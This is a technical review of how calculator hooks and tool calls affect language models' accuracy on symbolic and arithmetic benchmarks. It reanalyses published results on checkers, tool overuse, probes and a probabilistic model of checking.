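The problems come from *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a test of symbolic mathematics, where most of the work is rearranging formulas. *ASyMOB* starts with 100 problems: 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 on hypergeometric functions, which are a family of infinite series. It turns these into more than 35,000 variants by inserting letters, numbers or needlessly complicated expressions.

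The integral of x²eˣ is eˣ(x² − 2x + 2). If Fx replaces x in the exponent, the answer has to include several powers of F. The method stays the same, but there are more places to lose a factor. A model might mistakenly write (Fx)² = Fx². With F = 2 and x = 3, the left side is 36 and the right side is 18, so a program can detect the mistake without knowing what the problem asks.

Elimelech and colleagues picked 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems and ran each one five times with the checker and five times without it. They used three models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 12B. These have roughly 30, 4 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

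| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, plain → checked | 62.4% → 68.0% | 45.2% → 48.2% | 23.4% → 24.8% |
| Problems right in all five runs | 796 → 958 | 428 → 451 | 254 → 255 |
| Tokens per answer | 3,320 → 3,520 | 2,579 → 2,748 | 1,753 → 1,877 |
| Answers the checker interrupted | 53.1% | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Processor time per check | 24.6 ms | 24.7 ms | 22.1 ms |

Each model gave 13,500 answers with the checker and 13,500 without. Qwen3-30B got about 760 more answers right with the checker, which cut its wrong answers by 15%. Checking cut Gemma's wrong answers by about 5% and Qwen3-4B's by less than 2%. The Qwen3-4B result is the least certain, since its two scores have margins of error of 0.5 and 1.0 points.

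Checking added 6% to 7% to the number of tokens. The rollbacks deleted very little, so nearly all of the extra text came from the model redoing its work after an error message. If uninterrupted answers stayed the same length, each interrupted answer grew by about 380 tokens for Qwen3-30B and 570 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-30B used roughly 3,600 extra tokens for each additional right answer, about the length of one solution, while Qwen3-4B used about 8,900, the length of about five solutions.

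### The gain comes from flagged answers

Elimelech and colleagues also separated the answers in which the checker found an error from those in which it found none. They had a record of every flag for the checked runs, and they applied the same rules to the finished text of the plain runs to find where the checker would have flagged an error. Accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher with checking among the flagged answers, with no detectable difference among the rest.

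If the whole gain comes from flagged answers, then

overall gain ≈ share of answers flagged × gain among flagged answers.

| | Share flagged | Gain among flagged answers | Product | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 53.1% | 10.2 points | 5.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 41.5% | 6.4 points | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 6.0 points | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |

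The products are slightly too low. The share of flagged answers differed by up to two percentage points between plain and checked runs, and accuracy among unflagged answers also varied a little by chance.

Until the first flag, the model writes just as it would without a checker, so an answer with no flags is in effect a plain answer. The matching scores for unflagged answers therefore suggest that the comparison was fair, but they don't show that checking does no harm. Any right answers that checking broke would be among the flagged ones, where it repaired more answers than it broke.

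### How many errors it caught and how many the models fixed

Coverage, the share of wrong plain answers in which the checker found an error, ranged from 22% to 72% depending on the model. The other wrong answers had errors it couldn't test, such as a bad strategy or a mistake in prose. Of the flagged wrong answers, 21% to 51% ended up right with checking, which is the recovery rate.

Elimelech and colleagues give these figures only as ranges, but we can learn more about each model from the totals. Qwen3-4B got 76.6% of its plain answers wrong, and the checker flagged only about 22% of all its answers, so the checker can't have caught more than 29% of the wrong ones.

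Qwen3-4B also made poor use of the checks. At least 77% of its flagged answers were wrong, but checking raised accuracy on them by only six points. For Qwen3-30B, no more than 51% of the flagged answers were wrong, and accuracy rose by 10.2 points. After subtracting any right answers that became wrong, the share of flagged wrong answers fixed was at least a fifth for Qwen3-30B and at most 8% for Qwen3-4B.

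These net figures are much lower than the published recovery rates, which don't count right answers that turned wrong. Even with the lowest coverage and recovery rate in the two ranges, Qwen3-4B should have turned this share of its answers from wrong to right:

76.6% × 22% × 21% = 3.5%.

Its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. If both figures come from the same runs, about two answers in 100 must have gone from right to wrong. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B, using the highest figures in the ranges, gives 13.8% of answers repaired against a gain of 5.6 points, so up to eight answers in 100 could have gone from right to wrong.

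The checker may not have broken them. If the recovery rate compares separate runs of the same problem, some answers would have changed from wrong to right, or right to wrong, on a second attempt even without the checker. Comparing two plain runs would show how often this happens. Elimelech and colleagues have five plain runs of every problem but don't report that comparison.

### Why did the checker flag so many right answers?

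Without checking, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but the checker would have flagged at least 53% of all its answers. Even if the checker had caught every wrong answer, at least 15% of all answers would have been flagged despite being correct.

The true number must be higher, because coverage was at most 72%. So out of every 100 answers, at most 27 were wrong and flagged, and at least 26 were right but flagged anyway.

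| Per 100 plain answers from Qwen3-30B | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | At least 26 | At most 27 | 53 |
| Not flagged | At most 36 | At least 11 | 47 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

So about half of the flagged answers, or more, would have been right without any help. There are several possible reasons.

Some of the flags are probably false alarms. Shalyt and colleagues accept an answer if its value differs from the reference by less than 0.002%. The checker follows the same procedure, and if it also uses the same tolerance, it would reject ln 2 = 0.693, which is correctly rounded but off by 0.02%. Other false alarms may come from equations that the model was about to solve or that hold only under the problem's assumptions.

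In other cases, the model may have made a real mistake and then corrected it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of several models. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered from the errors on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of problems from MATH500, a harder set. On another 20.1% of GSM8K problems and 10.8% of MATH500 problems, its reasoning ended with a wrong result but its final answer was right.

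However, Phan and colleagues rarely saw this with mistakes the models had made themselves. When a model answered correctly, its reasoning was typically correct throughout. If that were also true of Qwen3-30B on symbolic problems, most of the flags on right answers would be false alarms. But real slips in right answers are not always rare. In the engineering test by Gull and colleagues, up to 23% of a model's right answers contained a flagged slip, and experts confirmed most of the flags they reviewed.

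A mistake may also have no effect on the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that had led to right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, only 3.9% of the continuations on GSM8K ended in a wrong answer. The model usually continued with the right values, as if the faulty step weren't there. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic exercises, 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer.

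A hook that interrupts the model to correct a slip is therefore more useful on hard problems, where the slip is much more likely to spoil the answer. Interrupting gains little on an easy problem because the model would probably have reached the right answer anyway. Jia and Mu also tested a model trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found that it carried errors forward less often. A stronger reasoner may therefore need fewer interruptions, though both of these experiments used planted errors.

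The simplest way to settle the question would be to read a sample of the flagged lines, as the engineering experts did. Elimelech and colleagues don't report how many false alarms there were.

### Which problems benefit?

A checker can't raise accuracy on problems that the model already solves every time, and it can't help much with problems that are too hard for the model. Elimelech and colleagues grouped the problems by how often each model solved them without checking, to find out which problems the gains came from.

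Grouping problems by difficulty can mislead if the same plain runs are used both to form the groups and to measure plain accuracy. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and the checker has no effect. In four plain runs, the model will solve about 62 of the problems every time by luck. If we call those the easy problems, their plain accuracy is 100%. In a checked run, the model will solve only about half of them, so the checker will appear to have cut accuracy by half. On the 62 or so problems that the model failed all four times, the checker will appear to have raised accuracy from zero to about 50%.

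Elimelech and colleagues avoided this by using the results of four plain runs to group the problems, and the fifth run to compare plain and checked accuracy. In the example, the model would also solve about half of the 62 problems in the fifth plain run, so the apparent damage would disappear. They did this with each of the five runs held out in turn and averaged the results.

| Model | Where the gains fell |
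|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Problems solved one to three times out of four gained 8.4 to 8.8 points and supplied about 82% of the total gain |
| Gemma 4 12B | Every group improved except the problems solved four times out of four |
| Qwen3-4B | Problems solved once out of four supplied about 67% of the total gain |

Qwen3-4B gained accuracy but not reliability because most of its extra right answers were on problems that it usually fails, so they hardly affected the number it solved all five times. Suppose checking raises the chance of solving a problem by nine points. If the model starts at 25%, its chance of getting five right answers in a row goes from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it starts at 75%, the chance goes from 24% to 42%. Qwen3-30B also improved on problems that it usually solves, and the number it solved all five times rose by a fifth.

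The problems that a model solved four times out of four are the most useful for judging whether checking does harm. Accuracy on them changed little, which is better evidence than the comparison of unflagged answers because this group can include answers that the checker interrupted. But this is a net figure. A model solved some of these problems four times partly by luck, so a few repairs could have offset a few broken answers.

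### The Game of 24

Bhat and colleagues tested their system on 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles with a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, which solved 95% of them unaided.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens compared with plain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 95.0% | 100% |
| A language model reviews the finished answer | 96.1% | 116.3% |
| A program checks during reasoning | 97.2% | 61.6% |
| A program checks finished answers, up to four attempts | 99.5% | 106.0% |
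| A program checks during reasoning and afterwards, up to four attempts | 99.5% | 69.0% |

Checking during reasoning solved about 30 more puzzles than plain generation and used 38% fewer tokens. It also beat reviewing finished answers by 1.1 points, but that is within the margin of error if the runs are treated as independent. This second comparison changes both the timing and the checker, because a program checked during reasoning and a language model reviewed the finished answers.

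The last two rows are a fairer test of timing, since the same program did the checking in both. With this puzzle and this model, checking early saved tokens but left accuracy unchanged.

Most of the saving probably came from letting the model stop as soon as the program confirmed a solution, which a calculator hook can't do. Bhat and colleagues also tried a rule that stopped the model, without a checker, once it had proposed the same expression several times in a row. This rule cut token use by 32%, with accuracy at 95.5%.

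A smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, gained less. Its accuracy went from 92.7% to 93.5%, or about 11 puzzles, with 10% fewer tokens.

Another puzzle experiment shows why such gains can carry over poorly to ordinary sums. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku made one deduction at a time while a program checked it against the earlier ones. The model solved none of 14 logic puzzles with a plain chain of thought, 12 with checking, and all 14 when the program also suggested what to work out next. In a separate comparison, it solved every puzzle with suggestions alone and 72% with checking alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from guidance that a calculator can't give.

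Usmanova and colleagues also tried eight math word problems, and the model solved all of them both with a plain chain of thought and with checking. On six financial problems, it solved five without checking and six with it. These samples are far too small to measure a benefit or rule out harm, but they show the same difficulty as GSM8K, which is that checking can't improve the results when a model already gets the arithmetic right.

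### What this means for plain arithmetic

Plain arithmetic should be easier to check than algebra. It should also be easier to correct, because the message about a wrong calculation contains the right result. So I expect a recovery rate above the 21% to 51% that Elimelech and colleagues measured, at least when the arithmetic slip caused the wrong answer.

Shalyt and colleagues made some variants in the symbolic test closer to arithmetic by replacing letters with whole numbers of up to ten digits, so the model has to handle large numbers as well as formulas. Elimelech and colleagues report only combined scores, although separate results for those variants would be the best available evidence on arithmetic.

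We also don't know whether stronger models would benefit. Among the three models in the experiment, the most accurate one gained the most, because it was better at using the error messages. That trend can't continue indefinitely, since a model with fewer wrong answers has less to repair. An earlier result from Shalyt and colleagues also suggests that the gains shrink. On their full test, encouraging GPT-4o to run code raised its score from 16.8% to 35.3%, but o4-mini, a stronger model, scored 76.1% with code and 78.1% without. A hook might help more because it doesn't rely on the model to use a tool well, but there are no results for a hook on a model that strong.

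The figures for Qwen3-30B suggest how careful a checker would need to be with a better model. Take a model that is right 95% of the time, and assume the highest coverage and recovery rate in the published ranges. The most that checking could add is

5% × 72% × 51% = 1.8 points.

If the checker flagged the same share of right answers as it did for Qwen3-30B, at least 42%, it would interrupt 40 right answers for every 100 answers the model gave. Turning two of those into wrong answers would cancel the gain. If the checker flagged 10% of right answers, it could turn almost a fifth of the flagged ones into wrong answers before overall accuracy fell. In the engineering test, where the program allowed for correct rounding, it flagged fewer than 10% of right answers for eight of the eleven models.

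## Why can offering a calculator lower scores on easy problems, and how can that be avoided?

A model that calls a calculator itself needs instructions for using it, and has to write the requests and work the results into its solution. All of this can disrupt an answer that would have been right. GPT-3.5 lost five points on GSM8K when de Mijolla and colleagues gave it a calculator through ReAct, and some newer models have lost far more.

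### Simple and complex problems

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models for this kind of damage. Each model first answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions eight times without tools. A question counted as simple for a model that got it right in at least four of the eight runs, and as complex otherwise. Each model then answered every question eight more times with the option of running code in a Python interpreter, which can do everything a calculator does and much more.

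| | Simple problems, without → with Python | Complex problems, without → with Python | Calls per simple problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six frontier models | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 9.0% → 20.1% | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% → 79.7% | 16.9% → 52.8% | 0.68 |
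| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 26.1% → 54.5% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.44 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9% → 96.9% | 19.3% → 52.7% | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% → 97.6% | 8.1% → 10.3% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% → 39.4% | 23.2% → 8.9% | 0.70 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that tools are crucial for complex problems but that models should avoid them on simple ones.

Two models improved on simple problems when given tools. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, but its scores imply that it solved only 36% of GSM8K without tools. That is hard to believe, because the same model completed 99% of GSM8K solutions correctly when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it the opening steps. The marking program may have failed to read many of its answers. The other model, SimpleTIR-7B, learned to reason with Python during training, so taking Python away may have hurt its performance.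 Its training also filtered out attempts with wasted turns, which probably taught it to call Python only when doing so was useful.

### How much of the drop is luck?

Zeng and colleagues used the same eight runs to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools, so luck raises the simple group's baseline and lowers the complex group's.

Suppose a model always solves 900 problems out of 1,000 and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 100. In eight runs, it will solve about 64 of those 100 at least four times.

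| | Problems | First eight runs | Next eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 964 | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| Complex | 36 | 31.2% | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Luck alone takes 0.7 points from the simple group and gives the complex group almost 19. The same number of right answers has moved in both cases, but the simple group is much larger. In general,

expected drop in simple group = (complex problems ÷ simple problems) × expected rise in complex group.

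This gives a rough ceiling for the real experiment. The table assumes that each model's true success rate on its complex problems was 50%, which is generous for problems it solved less than half the time. It compares the resulting drop with the one Zeng and colleagues measured. The last column combines the two groups, which removes the effect of sorting.

| | Measured drop on simple problems | Most that sorting could plausibly explain | Change on all problems |
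|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3 points | 1.8 points | −3.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.5 points | 6.6 points | −2.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.1 points | 1.4 points | −4.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.8 points | 5.3 points | −9.5 points |
| GLM-4.6 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.2 points | 5.6 points | −43.2 points |

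The true effect of sorting is probably well below these ceilings. GPT-5.2 solved its complex problems in fewer than one of eight runs on average, and a problem it had an even chance of solving would be solved that rarely only about 4% of the time. So sorting does not explain most of the loss on simple problems, except perhaps for the models that lost very little. Accuracy across all problems fell for 13 of the 15 models with published group sizes. The gains on complex problems are less certain. GPT-5.2's six-point gain, on only 59 problems, could be luck. Holding out a run, as Elimelech and colleagues did, would have avoided the sorting artefact.

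The loss depends heavily on the set-up. Based on the group scores, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 87.5% of GSM8K with Python, four points less than without it. Elsewhere in the same paper, the model's score with Python is 60.7%, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that adding tools makes comparisons with plain reasoning more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

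Zeng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to calls adding text to the context without useful information. GPT-5.2's results don't fit that explanation well. It made 0.10 calls per simple problem, so at most one attempt in ten included a call. Even after subtracting the most that sorting could explain, a quarter of those attempts would have had to go from right to wrong for the calls to explain the rest of the drop. SimpleTIR made twelve times as many calls, and its score improved. For GPT-5.2, the change of instructions may have lowered the score more than running code did.

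### Needing a calculator and gaining from one

Wu and colleagues separate two things that an average score mixes together. A model needs a tool for a problem if it fails without it. The tool's utility is the difference it makes:

utility = score with the tool − score without it.

In arithmetic, each score is 0 or 1, so utility is 1 when the calculator corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 when the score stays the same. A model can gain from the calculator only if it needs it, and even then it may not gain.

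Wu and colleagues measured utility by running seven models without a tool, with a forced tool call, and with the choice left to the model. Two of the three calculator tasks were pure multiplication, with 1,000 problems each. In one, the models multiplied several numbers of up to four digits, and in the other, they squared a number with 4 to 40 digits. In the third task, GSM-Hard, the models also had to work out what to calculate.

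On the products, the calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer from Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Qwen3-30B, and made almost none of their right answers wrong. These models also got almost all the squares right with it. On GSM-Hard, the calculator corrected some wrong answers for every model but also made some right ones wrong, most noticeably for Gemma, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.2 3B. So calling a calculator did little harm to most models when the whole task was one calculation, but more when they had to fit it into a longer solution.

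Llama 3.2 3B did badly everywhere. On GSM-Hard, using the calculator corrected 10 of its answers and made 219 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 16 points. On the products, it corrected none and made 166 wrong. The model got all 1,000 squares wrong with and without the calculator, though it called the calculator every time when it had a choice. The calculator was working, so the model must have been sending it the wrong expressions or failing to use the results.

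Wu and colleagues limited every reply to 512 tokens. Qwen3-30B wrote more than six times that many tokens per answer on the symbolic problems that Elimelech and colleagues used. The limit may therefore make a model appear to need a calculator to multiply two long numbers, even if it could do so without one in a longer reply. The limit matters less for simple word problems, but it could still cut off a solution before the answer.

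### Where the right answers go

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates some of the possible causes by testing models on 500 GSM8K questions with a calculator as the only tool. Each question appeared in its original form and in four altered versions, with changes such as irrelevant background or added words like "reportedly". The calculator lowered scores even on the original questions, from 93.2% to 75.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 94.0% to 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, so the alterations can't be the main cause of the losses.

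Zhang and colleagues added the parts of a calculator call one at a time. They also tried a calculator that returned the right final answer whatever the model asked it to calculate.

| What the model had | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| The format for tool calls, but no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| A dummy calculator that returned nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
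| A working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| A calculator that returned the final answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the fall between the second and third rows as the harm done by the calling procedure, and the rise to the fourth as the benefit of real calculation. But the dummy calculator also doesn't return the result of the model's calculation, so these differences probably overstate both effects. Comparing the second row directly with the fourth avoids this problem. By that comparison, the format caused 12.8 points of Qwen3-32B's 15.6-point loss, but only 4.0 of GPT-4.1-mini's 14.1 and 0.6 of Qwen3-4B's 33.4, and using the calculator caused the rest.

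We can also use the paper's breakdown of wrong answers to work out how many answers the calculator corrected and how many it made wrong, compared with an ordinary chain of thought.

| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 117 of 364 | 951 of 2,136 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69 of 215 | 460 of 2,285 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 232 | 408 of 2,268 |

The calculator corrected 24% to 32% of the wrong answers, but it also made 18% to 45% of the right answers wrong, and there were far more right answers to begin with. Some answers would have changed by chance, but chance can't explain why so many more got worse than got better.

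The most common fault was making too few successful calculator calls to complete the calculation. This happened in 51% to 70% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. The model may have stopped early, or done the remaining arithmetic itself and got it wrong.

Badly formed calls caused few of these failures, but they can be a serious problem in other set-ups. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote that it was going to call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the model Tongyi DeepResearch failed to call a tool correctly when the tool's definition meant the same as in training but used different syntax.

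A model can also fail to use a correct result. GPT-4.1-mini still got 18% of the questions wrong when the calculator returned the final answer, twice its error rate without a calculator. With the working calculator, 93 of its 585 wrong answers came after its last call had returned the correct answer.

Tools can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), a Qwen3-30B model with tools wrote 31% fewer reasoning tokens on math problems and lost 4.1 points of accuracy. A programming version of the model wrote 43% fewer and gained 10.5 points, so shorter reasoning isn't always worse. The programming version was probably better at translating the problems into code.

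### What a hook avoids

A calculator hook avoids most of these faults because the prompt doesn't mention the calculator or give a format for calling it. The model therefore can't write a bad call, and nothing in the prompt encourages it to skip steps that a tool could do. It writes its usual solution, and if every calculation passes the check, the hook adds nothing to the text.

After a failed check, the model still has to use the corrected number. A model that uses results as poorly as Llama 3.2 3B might therefore not benefit from checking, especially if the hook sends a message instead of correcting the line itself.

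A hook can also cause some of the same problems as a fixed format, as happened when de Mijolla and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one sentence at a time. A hook that reads ordinary text as the model writes it doesn't need such restrictions.

### Telling the model to call less

For models that call a calculator themselves, the simplest remedy is a prompt that discourages needless calls. Sun, Liu and colleagues tried this on 15 types of task, including arithmetic, factual questions and tracing computer programs, each at three levels of difficulty. Easy arithmetic tasks were problems such as 235 × 48, while hard ones involved numbers in the trillions. By default, the models called tools freely, with Qwen3-1.7B making 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

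Telling six models that calls were expensive lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. Forbidding tools altogether lowered it by 18.1 points even on the easy tasks. Two features of these tasks help explain the apparent contradiction with the GSM8K results. Many take a single step, so a call can't disrupt a long solution. "Easy" also meant only that models could usually solve the task unaided, which left room for a tool to help.

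Another approach is to make the choice of tool a separate step. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) proposes having the model make this choice in ordinary language, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem and follow a strict format at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues instead tried to get their models to call the calculator more, because the models often made too few calls. They trained a small program to decide, whenever the model was about to answer, whether it should make another call first. On a held-out set of questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding a review after each calculation raised it to 74.9%. The model scored 82.6% on the same questions without a calculator.

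### Predicting need from the model's internal state

A token's hidden state is the set of numbers that represents it inside a model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers. Sun, Liu and colleagues had each model try tasks without tools and recorded which ones it failed. They then trained a probe to predict failure from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

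Given one task that the model fails unaided and one that it solves, the probe scores the failed task higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. A program then begins the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", which the model continues. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, and the probe took less than a millisecond. The method is therefore a good way to save calls, but these results don't show that it stops a calculator from lowering scores on easy problems.

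Wu and colleagues trained a similar predictor and used it to decide when to call the calculator. The table compares this predictor with the models' own choices. The figures in brackets are the share of problems on which the calculator ran.

| | GSM-Hard, own choice → predictor | Products, own choice → predictor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% (31%) → 67% (27%) | 100% (61%) → 91% (4%) |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 61% (63%) → 62% (34%) | 100% (97%) → 96% (59%) |
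| Qwen3-30B, instruction version | 59% (56%) → 60% (38%) | 100% (100%) → 90% (19%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% (94%) → 59% (29%) | 100% (100%) → 88% (55%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 51% (5%) → 43% (43%) | 29% (11%) → 39% (71%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% (97%) → 10% (86%) | 0% (100%) → 13% (85%) |

On GSM-Hard, where calls could do harm, making fewer of them helped five of the six models, though usually by only one to three points. On the products, the first four models lost 4 to 12 points because the predictor skipped calls that would have helped. Predicting need did not help Mistral on GSM-Hard, where it called the calculator more often and lost eight points because it could not always use the calculator well when it needed it. Wu and colleagues also tried to predict a call's utility directly, which was much harder because utility depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with the result.

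### Penalising needless calls in training

Training can also discourage needless calls. Zeng and colleagues collected pairs of answers to the same question, one with few calls and one with many, and trained models to prefer the one with few. ReTool-32B, a model trained to use Python, went from 2.5 calls per GSM8K question to 0.5, and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. Qwen3-8B went from 2.2 calls to 1.6, and its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.6%. Without Python, the two models had scored about 95% and 96%, so the training seems to have recovered some of the accuracy they lost when given the tool.

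Zeng and colleagues trace part of the overuse to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Without a penalty for calls, a call increases the expected reward even if it only slightly improves the chance of success. During this kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem.

They therefore added a penalty. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but a right answer also loses 0.05 for each call. Let p be the model's chance of success without a call and q its chance with one. The expected rewards are

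without a call: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

with one call: 0.95q − (1 − q) = 1.95q − 1.

A call is worthwhile only if 1.95q is greater than 2p, where p and q are the model's chances of success without and with the call. Since q can't exceed 1, a call is never worthwhile on a problem that the model solves more than 97.5% of the time without one. At p = 50%, a call is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success to at least 51.3%. The penalty therefore discourages calls on easy problems but still leaves a reason to make them on hard ones.

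With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls on GSM8K fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per question, while its accuracy stayed at about 92%. A 32-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and its accuracy rose from 94.1% to 94.9%. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8% and the larger model's rose from 56.9% to 59.2%, but with only 30 problems, these differences are too small to mean much.

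### Flagging doubtful sums without a calculator

A probe can also predict errors in individual sums. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. Each probe read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the result. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong sums, the best probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right. Other probes could often recover the correct first digit even when the model wrote a different one.

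The researchers then applied the probes to addition-only GSM8K problems with new three-digit numbers. The model had to write each step in a fixed format, and probes trained on plain sums predicted errors with about 85% accuracy. When a probe flagged a step, a program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and the model tried the addition again without a calculator.

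Out of 685 steps, the chosen probe flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and kept all 22 right ones. With a more forceful message stating that the step was definitely wrong, it corrected 16 and changed one right step to a wrong one. Keeping all 22 is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if a message made the model change one right answer in ten to a wrong one, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no such changes in 22 steps.

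The test set also contained far more errors than usual, roughly half. In its normal output, the model got 94.1% of correctly formatted steps right. If the probe flagged right and wrong steps at the same rates as in the test set, it would flag about 30 wrong steps and 60 right ones in every 1,000, so two flags in three would be false alarms. A calculator checking the same 1,000 steps would find all 59 errors without a false alarm and could supply the right answers. The probes are also less accurate on ordinary text. The best one reached 72% accuracy when the model reasoned in its own format.

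### Does selection matter when a check takes milliseconds?

Choosing when to call a tool makes sense if each call costs money, takes time or risks disrupting the solution. A hook's checks have almost none of these drawbacks. Elimelech and colleagues' checks took about 25 milliseconds each and didn't delay the model. Skipping sums that look easy would save very little, and any errors in them would go unnoticed. De Mijolla and colleagues found that accuracy fell when their hook skipped more sentences.

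Being selective could be more useful after a check has failed, because interrupting the model is more disruptive than checking its arithmetic. At least half of the Qwen3-30B answers that Elimelech and colleagues' checker flagged would probably have been right anyway. A probe might help identify those answers so the hook could leave them alone. None of these experiments tested that, and it would require a different probe, trained to predict whether the final answer will be right despite the error. The probe would also require access to the model's hidden states, which a hook that only reads text doesn't need.

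## What happens when the checker is wrong or the model ignores it?

Flagging a step doesn't always improve the answer. The checker may flag a correct step, or the model may keep a wrong number that the checker correctly flagged. Bhat and colleagues describe both failures with a simple chain of probabilities. They find that when a model rarely makes mistakes, whether checking helps depends largely on false alarms.

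### A chain of right and wrong states

Suppose a solution is either right or wrong after each step, and the next step can make a right solution wrong or a wrong one right. Bhat and colleagues count a solution as right if it breaks none of the rules the checker enforces. For a calculator hook, that would mean the solution doesn't depend on an uncorrected arithmetic error.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
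| δ | Slip rate: the chance that a right solution goes wrong at the next step, without help |
| γ | Self-recovery rate: the chance that a wrong solution comes right at the next step, without help |
| β | Detection rate: the chance that the checker flags a wrong solution |
| β′ | The chance that the checker lets a right solution pass, so that 1 − β′ is the false-alarm rate |
| φ_fix | The chance that an intervention puts a wrong solution right |
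| φ_safe | The chance that an intervention leaves a right solution right |

Without a checker, the share of right solutions, q, settles at the level where equal numbers go wrong and come right at each step. That means δq = γ(1 − q), so

q = γ/(δ + γ).

With a checker, a right solution can stay right in two ways. It can pass the check and avoid a slip, or it can set off a false alarm and survive the intervention. The chance that it stays right is therefore

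a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe.

A wrong solution can come right because the checker flags it and the intervention works, or because the checker misses it and the model recovers unaided. The chance of this is

b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ.

The long-run share of right solutions is now b/(1 − a + b), by the same reasoning as before. Comparing the two shares shows that checking does at least as well as plain generation when

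γ/δ ≤ b/(1 − a).

The left side gives the long-run odds that a solution is correct without checking, and the right side gives the odds with checking. If a model never recovers from its own errors, γ is zero and checking can't make the long-run result worse.

### Hard and easy arithmetic

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how the checker can help or hurt. In the hard case, the model makes an error on 2% of steps and rarely recovers. In the easy case, it makes an error on 0.05% of steps and recovers half the time, but the checker raises more false alarms.

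| | Hard arithmetic | Easy arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Slip rate, δ | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Self-recovery rate, γ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Detection rate, β | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right solutions passed, β′ | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Successful repairs, φ_fix | 0.5 | 0.5 |
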